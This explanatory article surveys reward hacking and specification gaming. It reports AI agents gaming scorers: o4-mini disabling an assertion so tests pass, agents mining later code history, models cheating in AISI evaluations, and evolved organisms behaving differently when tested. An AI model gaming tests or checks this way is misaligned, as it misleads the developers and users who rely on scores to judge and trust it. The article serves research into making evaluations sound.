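# AI agents reaching goals by routes their evaluators never considered

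## What counts as an unintended solution

An unintended solution is a way of reaching a task's goal, or its score, that the task's designers did not have in mind. In one test, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.5 act as an airline's customer-service agent under a policy that forbids changes to the cheapest tickets. When passengers asked for a change, the model often upgraded the ticket to a class that permits changes and then changed the flight. The test's automatic scoring counted this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

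Researchers have shared such stories for decades. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of one troublesome kind by 2020, when they published *Specification gaming*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 more cases of machines surprising people, in good ways and bad, including 16 new accounts from the scientists involved. The systems range from evolved circuits to agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as running programs, to complete a task. They all involve an optimizer, which is any process that searches for whatever scores highest. Examples of optimizers include evolution in software, an agent in training, and a community of players looking for the fastest way through an old video game.

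### Four things that can come apart

The airline test makes a good specimen because it pulls apart four things that people tend to treat as one.

Whether a solution is unintended depends first on what the task's designer wanted. The designer builds the task and the evaluator uses it to judge a system, though they are often the same people. The designers at Sierra, the company whose benchmark τ2-bench contains the airline, wanted agents to refuse requests to modify a basic economy booking.

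Whether the rules allow a solution is a separate question from whether the evaluators intended it. The policy prohibited modifying such a booking, but it let passengers change cabin class and let those in the higher classes change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 also found a second route, cancelling the booking and making a new one, which it reasoned was not a "modification".

The scorer is the automatic procedure that decides whether an agent did a task and how well. It usually checks something narrower than what the designer wants. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives an example from a programming benchmark, where OpenAI's model o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a built-in check that halts a program when something is wrong. The designers wanted working software, but the scorer checked whether a set of tests passed, and o4-mini made them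 pass by disabling the assertion.

The last consideration is what the environment makes possible. The environment is everything an agent can observe or act on during a task, including parts the designer forgot were reachable. In SWE-bench Verified, the same programming benchmark, agents repair old bugs in real open-source projects. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, reports that users of the benchmark discovered agents searching the project's stored history for information about later versions of the code. The designers pictured the project as it was at the time of the bug, but the copy on the machine also included some of this later information.

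The implementation gap is the difference between the environment the designer pictures and the one that was built. Dharna and colleagues explain that designers assume a model will approach a task roughly as a person would, so they leave constraints unstated, but the agent is bound only by the constraints that were programmed. Krakovna and colleagues add, in DeepMind's *Specification gaming*, that most of the false assumptions are details the designer never thought of. A better reward does not close the gap by itself, because even a reward that captured the task perfectly would depend on correct assumptions about the environment, as one co-author pointed out in a discussion of the article.

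DeepMind's researchers used an older three-part division, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. The fourfold version splits the blueprint into rules, scorer and environment, which is useful because many unintended solutions arise where those three are inconsistent.

### Names for the mismatches

A legitimate surprise is an unintended solution that follows the rules and achieves what the designers wanted. The usual example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled professional players and helped it win the game.

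A loophole is a route that earns the score without achieving what the designers wanted and without breaking any stated rule. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, instead of stacking it. A fuller reward would also have required the block to be upright and aligned with the blue one, conditions that are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block.

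Cheating is reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by its rules. This definition follows *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. Typical attempts were searching the internet for the answer and attacking a computer that was not the target. AISI uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, which is sensible when an evaluator has only a record of actions.

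| | Achieves what the designers wanted | Keeps to the stated rules | Earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate surprise | yes | yes | usually |
| Loophole | no | yes | yes |
| Cheating | sometimes | no | often, if nobody notices |

The airline agent doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. Anthropic calls its routes loopholes, meaning gaps in the policy's wording, but a loophole as defined above earns points, and these routes lost them. How to classify them depends on what we think the airline wants. If it wants passengers on cheap fares never to switch flights, the agent followed the policy's wording but defeated its purpose. If it wants anyone who needs flexibility to pay for it, then selling the upgrade first is good service, and the scorer misjudged a legitimate surprise. In its announcement of the model, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Anthropic leans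 towards the second reading and attributes the failing mark to the route being "unanticipated". Krakovna and colleagues concede that novel solutions in general lie on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and that nobody has an objective way to tell them apart.

Two umbrella terms remain, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming". Reward hacking means earning reward or score without doing the task as intended, so it covers loopholes and cheating but leaves out legitimate surprises. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, though *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats "reward hacking" as placing more emphasis on the scoring mechanism. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation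 of a scorer at any time, as Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in a footnote to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. The broad use suits a set of cases that includes both training runs and tests of finished models.

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the fix is to reward something else. In the second, the environment allows too much, and the fix is to correct a bug or enforce a constraint. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together make up the task.

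### A race that pays better unfinished

Suppose a designer wants an agent to learn to race a boat. A run lasts 100 steps, just long enough to drive the course. An untrained agent steers at random and never finishes, so it would learn nothing from a reward given only for finishing. The designer therefore places ten checkpoints along the course, one every ten steps, worth 1 point each. A floating target near the start is worth 3 points and appears at step 5 and every 5 steps after that. The optimizer's only instruction is to maximize points.

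Finishing the course earns 10 points. Circling beside the target for 100 steps earns 60, because the boat hits the target every 5 steps and each hit is worth 3 points. Mixing the two scores less than circling throughout, since ten steps of racing earn 1 point and ten steps of circling earn 6. So the optimizer makes the boat circle, and it never finishes the course.

The fault in this design comes from the combination of the side target's reward and how often the target reappears, so a designer who checked either one alone would have missed it. The side target is worth only 3 points, against 10 for the course, but it reappears every 5 steps, so hitting it repeatedly earns more than racing. If it reappeared only every 50 steps, two hits would earn 6 points and the boat would race. A bonus of more than 50 points for finishing would also make the boat race.

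Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of failure into a formal condition. Call a way of behaving a policy, π, and write J(π) for the total reward one can expect from it. Let J₁ be the reward the optimizer works with, the proxy, and J₂ the reward the designer really cares about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

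J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the designer's true objective. In the boat race, racing (π) scores 10 on the proxy and circling (π′) scores 60, but the designer values racing at 1, for the finish, and circling at 0, so the race is hackable.

An incomplete reward does not always rank a worse plan above a better one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, this never happens. If the owner rewards only the attic, it does happen, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2.

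For rewards along the way, like the checkpoints and the target, there is a known safe form. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in a result that *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates, that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they take the form

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Here φ assigns a fixed value to every situation, s is the situation before a move, s′ is the one after it, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the boat earns nothing in total for completing a closed loop, because its gains and losses cancel. The floating target gives 3 points a lap, so its reward cannot have this form. Krakovna and colleagues give the same diagnosis for a real boat-racing agent that went in circles.

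### Why the optimizer needs no motive

The search that produces the circling boat requires neither cunning nor stupidity. Early in training the boat steers at random. A few runs drift across the target and earn 3 or 6 points, while a run that passes two checkpoints earns 2. The training procedure makes the actions in the higher-scoring runs slightly more likely, so the next batch contains more hits, and after enough rounds the boat settles into a tight loop. Nothing in the procedure represents a finish line. Skalse and colleagues describe optimizing in similar terms, as a search that produces one candidate policy after another and tends to move towards higher reward. Such a process favors any policy that scores well, and Dharna and colleagues write that it "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole."

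Language models make it harder to say what counts as an unintended solution, because they can read the rules and sometimes the scoring code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of small tasks, one of which was to summarise an article whose file was empty. The model opened the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and wrote a summary anyway. In the airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a passenger with a death in the family and "This would be within policy!" about the upgrade route. Anthropic takes this as a sign of empathy. The text is certainly evidence that the model worked with the wording of the policy, but it is weaker evidence about motive. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, which would be surprising if the model had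 been determined to evade its instructions.

### Why the route matters as well as the result

For some purposes, it doesn't matter how the boat got its 60 points. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximize a given score may welcome a loophole as proof that it can.

Hamin and Edelman write in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that developers, users and independent testers run evaluations to follow what models can do and to inform decisions about using them in the real world. The score is used as an estimate of how a model will perform outside the test. When o4-mini disabled the assertion, it got the same score as a model that fixed the bug, and a company that relied on that score would have chosen a model that disables checks instead of fixing the code. This also distorts comparisons between models, since a model that keeps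 to the spirit of the task can score lower than one that does not.

For this reason Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, define cheating more broadly than AISI does. They count any exploitation of a gap between what a task should measure and how it was implemented, provided it spoils the measurement. NIST specifies that the evaluator's intent decides the matter, whether or not the model broke a rule. This definition includes loopholes and is the right one for judging whether a score is meaningful. A person deciding whether to trust an agent with real systems needs AISI's narrower definition, because an agent that exploits a gap in the rules calls for different precautions from one that breaks them.

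A scorer that accepts only the expected route can underrate a capable model as well as overrate a devious one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on τ2-bench's original airline section and 87.8% on a version that Anthropic corrected. The corrections covered other faults besides the ticket changes, so the ticket changes may explain only part of the difference.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a partial remedy for training, which is to log the real measure of success separately from the reward. In the race, that measure is the number of finishes, so the log would show 60 points and no finishes. Where no such count exists, someone has to read the transcript, the record of the agent's reasoning and actions during a run, and decide what kind of solution it shows.

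That decision leaves two questions open, and both arise in the airline test. The first is who or what deserves credit for the route. The model combined the upgrade and the flight change, but people had written the policy that permitted each of them. The second is whether anyone could have foreseen the route. Someone who read the two clauses together probably could have, but it is much less clear whether a designer could do the same for every pair of clauses, or for an environment with thousands of parts.

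## Evolved programs and creatures that met the score but not the intention

The boat race is an invented example, but by 1994 researchers who used artificial evolution to breed programs were seeing the same failure in real experiments. Their cases are a good place to start because the optimizer is simple. It changes its candidates at random and cannot read instructions, so it cannot be deliberately evading them.

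### How evolution in software works

Suppose a researcher wants a simulated robot with legs to walk. The computer generates a population of random controllers, each of them a list of numbers that determines how the joints move. It then repeats four steps:

1. It lets each controller drive the robot and gives the result a number. The code that computes this number is the fitness function. An obvious choice here is the distance the robot covers before it falls.
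2. It keeps the controllers with the highest numbers and deletes the rest, which is selection.
3. It copies the survivors until the population is back to full size, usually making more copies of the higher scorers.
4. It makes small random changes, called mutations, to the copies. Many systems also mix parts of two parents.

Many mutations are harmful or have no effect. A few raise the score, and selection keeps those, so improvements accumulate over the generations. Karl Sims, who bred virtual creatures in the early 1990s, typically kept a population of 300, let the best fifth survive each generation, and ran the process for 50 to 100 generations.

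Artificial evolution resembles horse breeding, except that selection uses only a fitness score, without a breeder looking at the candidates. Some experiments have no fitness function. Their programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory, and the ones that copy fastest become common.

### Ninety stories from a mailing list

Researchers used to share their odd results by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) to record these stories before they were lost. The organizers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The 2020 journal version contains 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers.

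"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases in which the researcher rewarded something other than what they wanted, which are mostly loopholes in the sense defined earlier. "Unintended debugging" covers candidates that exploited a bug in a simulator or a quirk of hardware. Legitimate surprises go under "exceeded experimenter expectations". "Convergence with biology" collects results that resemble nature, such as the parasites in Tom Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, which shed their own copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. The categories describe how each result compared with the researcher's expectations or with nature. The same kind of search, by copying, mutation and selection, produced all of the results.

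Lehman and colleagues attribute the earlier lack of published cases mainly to the habits of scientific publishing. A researcher whose creatures do something absurd fixes the fitness function and writes up the run that worked, and reviewers often penalize papers that also describe what went wrong. The absurd result is rarely relevant to the research question, and many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report.

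### Creatures that fell over

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks, with a simple network to drive the joints, and evolved body and network together. He wanted them to evolve ways of moving over land, and his fitness function was each creature's average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds.

Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A tall body gains speed as it topples, and that speed counted toward their score. Some creatures added a somersault, which carried them further. Sims responded by letting each creature finish falling before the clock started.

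It makes sense that falling came before walking, since a creature only has to be tall to fall, while walking requires several joints to move in the right order, which hardly ever happens in a random creature. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result, so a search that builds on whatever scores first will tend to find the loophole first.

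Peter Krcah, who bred similar creatures for jumping, ran into two loopholes in a row. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. Krcah then scored creatures by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground, and the scores improved almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a heavy head on top of a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot, which was the block being measured, swung up into the air.

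The second measure ruled out towers, the loophole Krcah had seen, but it relied on the block that started lowest staying lowest. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would probably have ruled out the somersault too. That fix is easy to suggest in hindsight, but the scores alone looked like success and gave no hint that it was needed.

In other cases, no expert would have thought to write down the missing condition. One team evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as earlier designs and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another team evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes from controlled explosions. The maps scored very well on a standard measure, but a specialist dismissed them at a glance as chaotic piles of polyhedra.

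### Repairs that repaired nothing

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. Its fitness function counts the tests that a candidate program passes. These tests include at least one that the original program fails because of the bug. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, gives a candid list of the results.

In one of the earliest trials, GenProg had to fix a web server with a security hole in its POST feature, which lets visitors send data to the server. The team supplied five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, and one that exposed the hole. GenProg deleted the POST feature, which closed the hole and passed the other five tests because none of them used POST. The team added a sixth test of normal behaviour and got a good repair.

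When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Adding more tests led to a better repair.

A third experiment compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the answer file and output nothing, which the comparison counted as a perfect match. Lehman and colleagues add that the deletion also gave perfect scores to the other candidates in the population, although those programs were still broken. The empty list is a loophole, but deleting the answers is closer to cheating because it interferes with the scorer and has nothing to do with repairing a program.

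Weimer compares GenProg to a child who gets into the bathtub but doesn't wash, because nobody mentioned washing. He also recommends asking, before using any test, whether it could be passed by an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes. The first question would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test in advance. Someone looking for these failures could therefore have foreseen at least some of them, though Weimer wrote the questions after years of being surprised by such failures.

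### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria's experiment involved a less obvious kind of selection. He used Avida, a system in which the digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves. Organisms that perform certain numerical tasks, such as adding two numbers, run their code faster and so copy themselves faster.

A lineage spreads more easily if it copies itself quickly and its copies survive mutation. In early experiments with evolving programs, researchers were puzzled to see the programs fill up with code that had no effect. This junk code protected them, because it made a random change more likely to hit something useless and leave the offspring intact. The protection matters most when mutations are frequent. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* confirmed, in digital organisms, a prediction that selection at high mutation rates favours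 the group of related variants with the highest average copying rate, even if the fastest individual is not in that group.

Ofria wanted to study this robustness by itself, so he had to stop the organisms from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

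Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually traced the rise to the test environment, which supplied the same input numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they passed the test as harmless and then copied quickly in the main environment. They didn't need any notion of being tested. The test selected for this behavior because the only faster mutants the system spared were those that happened to copy slowly on those inputs.

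Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one, so the inputs no longer gave the test away. This helped, but copying rates still rose slowly. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, at random. A mutant that performs a task with probability *p* passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and afterwards gets the extra speed with probability *p*, so any value between 0 and 1 gives it some chance of both passing and copying faster. If *p* is one half, half of these mutants pass. Since the test took place only when a mutation occurred, a mutant that had passed could go on making exact copies of itself without being tested again.

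Randomizing was enough in another experiment from the collection. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but they presented food and poison in strict alternation. The networks that evolved ignored the food and did the opposite of whatever had last been right. Shuffling the order removed the pattern and solved the problem. Randomizing the inputs did not solve Ofria's problem, because selection still rewarded any organism that was slow in the test and fast outside it, and organisms could also achieve that by behaving randomly. Ofria finally solved it by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors, so that a single lucky result in a separate test no longer protected a fast lineage.

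Accounts of the story differ slightly. In a 2005 interview in *Discover*, Ofria describes organisms that stopped processing numbers when they met the test inputs. Ellefsen and Clune (2015) write in *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*, an article for a laboratory trade magazine, that the organisms gave wrong answers to logic questions. In the collection, they stop copying themselves altogether. The organisms do worse in the test than outside it in all three versions, and the interview predates the collection by 13 years, so the core of the story seems reliable. The details are less certain, and the collection was meant to prevent this kind of drift.

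### How much the anecdotes prove

The collection is good evidence that these things happened, because the people who ran the experiments supplied and signed the accounts, and some of the behaviour is on film. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a reel of outtakes in which creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating".

The collection is much weaker evidence about how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of anecdotes that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". But they asked for surprising stories and kept about a third of those they received, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. A laboratory could have sent in the same anecdote whether one run in a thousand went wrong or every second run did. Many episodes must also have gone unrecorded as researchers retired, which biases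 the collection in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how frequent surprise is.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the repairs that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Most of the repaired programs gave wrong outputs even on the inputs in their own tests, but the scripts that ran the tests had errors and missed this. When the team reran GenProg with corrected scripts and stronger tests, it produced repairs for only 2 of 105 bugs, though both were correct. The anecdotes about GenProg were therefore typical of its reported repairs. Because the paper examined reported successes under weak tests, it provides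 little evidence about evolutionary search in general.

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, who created GenProg, have since defended some of its deletions in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025). They accept that tests only partly describe what a program should do, and that some program will always pass the tests but fail the full description. They object to treating every departure from the human programmer's fix as an error. One GenProg repair removed a faulty loop from a directory server, which limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag. The server defines only 30, so users would never notice. Another repair closed a security hole in a web application by disabling part of a text-replacement function, with no statistically detectable effect on the responses to past requests. If the hole is severe and nobody is available to write a proper fix, an owner might well want the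 function gone. Whether such a repair is a loophole or a legitimate surprise depends on what the owner wants, as it did with the airline's ticket policy.

### When a language model supplies the mutations

Newer systems keep the evolutionary cycle but replace random mutation with a language model that rewrites the code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a scorer that runs each program and returns a number, and the system passes some of the better programs to the model to produce the next generation.

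The change leads to more elaborate exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but gives no rate. One user's system created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve's developers had by then described the common exploits in a prompt for a second model, which criticises the user's scorer before the run begins. This catches many problems, but new ones still emerge during the search.

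Some of the failures resemble GenProg's. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports an attempt to evolve a better way to spread work across the "experts", or specialised parts, of a large model. The evolved program balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers also found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model writing the code could rewrite whole files than when they confined it to limited edits.

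Such confinement works only if something enforces it. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolving program had to choose which pieces of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The scorer did not check that the number of pieces matched the limit, and the search exploited this until the researchers added the check. In another run, the model prompted to suggest improvements changed code that the researchers had marked as locked. The default prompt did not mention the markers, and the software did not enforce them.

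A single exploit can ruin the rest of an evolutionary run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a program with an inflated score becomes the favoured parent, so its trick spreads through the population and later generations merely refine it. Vesper, the system the paper introduces, has a separate agent read the code of every candidate that passes the scorer. Vesper then bars any candidate the agent judges to be an exploit from having offspring.

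## Evolved circuits and simulated bodies that used physics the designers left out

Karl Sims's falling creatures obeyed the physics of their simulated world, but Sims had chosen the wrong thing to measure. Other creatures in the same project moved as the score required, but in ways no real body could. Hayles describes some in *The Power of Simulation* that grew paddle-like appendages and travelled by hitting themselves with them.

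No real animal can propel itself by hitting its own body with a paddle. The paddle pushes the body forward, but the body pushes the paddle back just as hard, so the creature's total momentum doesn't change. Sims's simulator had a bug in its treatment of momentum, and the blows gave these creatures a net push. The problem was an implementation gap, because the goal of moving quickly was sound but the code didn't produce the physics Sims had pictured.

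Hayles is a literary scholar writing about Sims's video, and the paddles don't appear in Sims's own technical papers. But Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, describe something similar in creatures bred for jumping. The creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. The two accounts may describe the same bug.

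In a passage that Hayles quotes, Sims warned that any bug that lets energy leak into a simulation, even a rounding error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". "Inevitably" is a little strong, because a run of 300 creatures over 100 generations tests at most 30,000 bodies, and a bug that helps only with one exact and unlikely movement could easily go undiscovered. Selection is much better at finding a bug that helps a little when exploited crudely and more when exploited well, because later generations can improve on the crude version.

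### How fast twitching created energy

Sims's swimming creatures exploited a bug of that kind. A simulator computes motion in short time steps rather than continuously. Sims first used the simplest method, explicit Euler, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for typical motion, but that some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

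A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy came from. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, and w its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. The spring accelerates the weight by −w²x. With a time step of h, the Euler method computes the next position and velocity as

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x.

The energy, for a weight of one unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + w²x²). A real frictionless spring would keep this constant. In the simulation, the energy after one step is

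E′ = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²].

Multiplying this out gives one term of −2hw²xv and another of +2hw²xv, which cancel. What remains is

E′ = (1 + (wh)²) E.

So every step multiplies the energy by the same factor, whatever the position of the weight. That factor is always greater than 1, so the error never averages out. The table gives the result after 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, or one simulated second.

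| Angular frequency w | Swings per second | Energy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.01 times the original |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 50 | 8 | 4.9 billion times |

The simulator's error is about 1% for a slowly swaying tail, too small for a designer to notice by watching, but the same equations produce a huge error for a part that twitches eight times a second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, and the simulated water drained energy from them, so a creature gained energy overall only if it twitched fast enough for the error to add more than the drag removed. This need for speed probably explains why the creatures that exploited the error used small parts. In Sims's simulator, a joint's strength grew with the cross-section of the parts it joined, while their mass grew with their volume, so small parts could change direction fastest.

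Shorter time steps help, but they require far more computation. At w = 50, limiting energy growth to 1% per simulated second would take about 250,000 steps instead of 100. A better method, which takes much less computation, is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to move the weight. The spring's energy then fluctuates but doesn't keep growing, as long as wh is less than 2. Sims's published simulator used a more elaborate method that estimates the error and adjusts the step size accordingly, and it typically needed 30 to 150 steps per simulated second.

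Simulators with an adjustable time step can also be exploited. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the simulator then pushed them out with a force that took no energy from the robot. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, changed how the simulator calculated the time step and raised the minimum robot size. The higher minimum also excluded any small robots that might have moved without exploiting the error.

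In Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment, by contrast, the simulation failed because the forces were too large. Feldt wanted a controller that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier, and scored it partly by the stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious, since the problem was supposed to be hard. They were braking so hard that the number for the force became too big for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which was scored as a very gentle landing.

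### A digital chip that stopped behaving digitally

A researcher can avoid errors in simulated physics by testing every candidate on real hardware. Thompson did this in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* with a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

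This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while each wave lasts about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The circuit could use a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells, and 1,800 bits described its layout. Each generation contained 50 circuits. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone, in a new random order every time. Its score depended on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. Thompson weighted the averages so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output scored zero. Without the weighting, small measurement effects gave those circuits a few points, and the search got stuck on them.

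The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the experiment at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

As they evolved, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A designer treats each cell as a logic gate that outputs a 0 or a 1, but a cell is physically a small group of strongly amplifying transistors that can also produce voltages in between. Designers can ignore those voltages because they follow extra rules, such as synchronizing all the cells to a common clock. Thompson deliberately left those rules out, and the circuits evolved to use whatever the transistors happened to do.

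To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every connection that could lead to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires had such a route. Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values and kept each change only if the circuit still worked. That left 32 cells that the circuit needed, and some of them had no route to the output. The output of one was connected to nothing, yet fixing it severely damaged the circuit's performance. Fixing some of the others added stray pulses or a slight delay. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

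The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that occurred in the laboratory during the experiment. But when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

Thompson expected the circuit to fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He ran a milder test, moving the final population to a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score dropped by about 7%, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

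Thompson wanted to see what evolution could do with the real behaviour of silicon, so the circuit is a legitimate surprise. If a modem maker had used the same experiment to design a product, the circuit would have exploited a loophole, because the evaluation covered only one corner of one chip in one room.

### The oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search that used even more of its physical surroundings. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Ordinary oscillators take their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Layzell's circuits had ten transistors and no capacitors, on a board whose electronic switches could connect the transistors in any combination.

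A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score based only on the wave gave selection no differences between circuits to act on. Layzell therefore added points for the strength of the output, even if it was noise. The frequency counted only above 60 Hz, so that a circuit could not earn points for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The scorer sampled each circuit for two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to be scored as oscillation.

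The metal tracks printed on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They were connected to an open switch, which has such a high resistance that even a faint signal registers. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near.

Layzell had considered stray signals and excluded the obvious one. But the scoring rule was based on a model of the setup that left out the PCs and treated the tracks and switches as mere connections between the parts that mattered. So even a designer who expects a type of problem may not foresee every instance of it.

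Even circuits that did oscillate used things that Layzell had not counted as parts. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with the oscilloscope plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the new oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Layzell also simulated the working circuits, including all the stray capacitance that the real ones should have had, but the simulated versions did not oscillate, so the model was still missing something.

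Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio. The programmer has to decide in advance which signals exist and how they affect the circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the PCs. Their argument is convincing about new senses, but a simulation can still surprise its programmer in other ways. Sims chose every rule of his simulated water without knowing that the rules created energy.

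### What it costs to close the gap

The easiest remedy is to wait for an exploit and patch it, but this fixes only one exploit at a time. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, and the model gave this arrangement an excellent score. The physicists patched the model, the search found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. They had presumably tested the model on the kinds of arrangements that real carbon forms, but an optimizer isn't limited to those.

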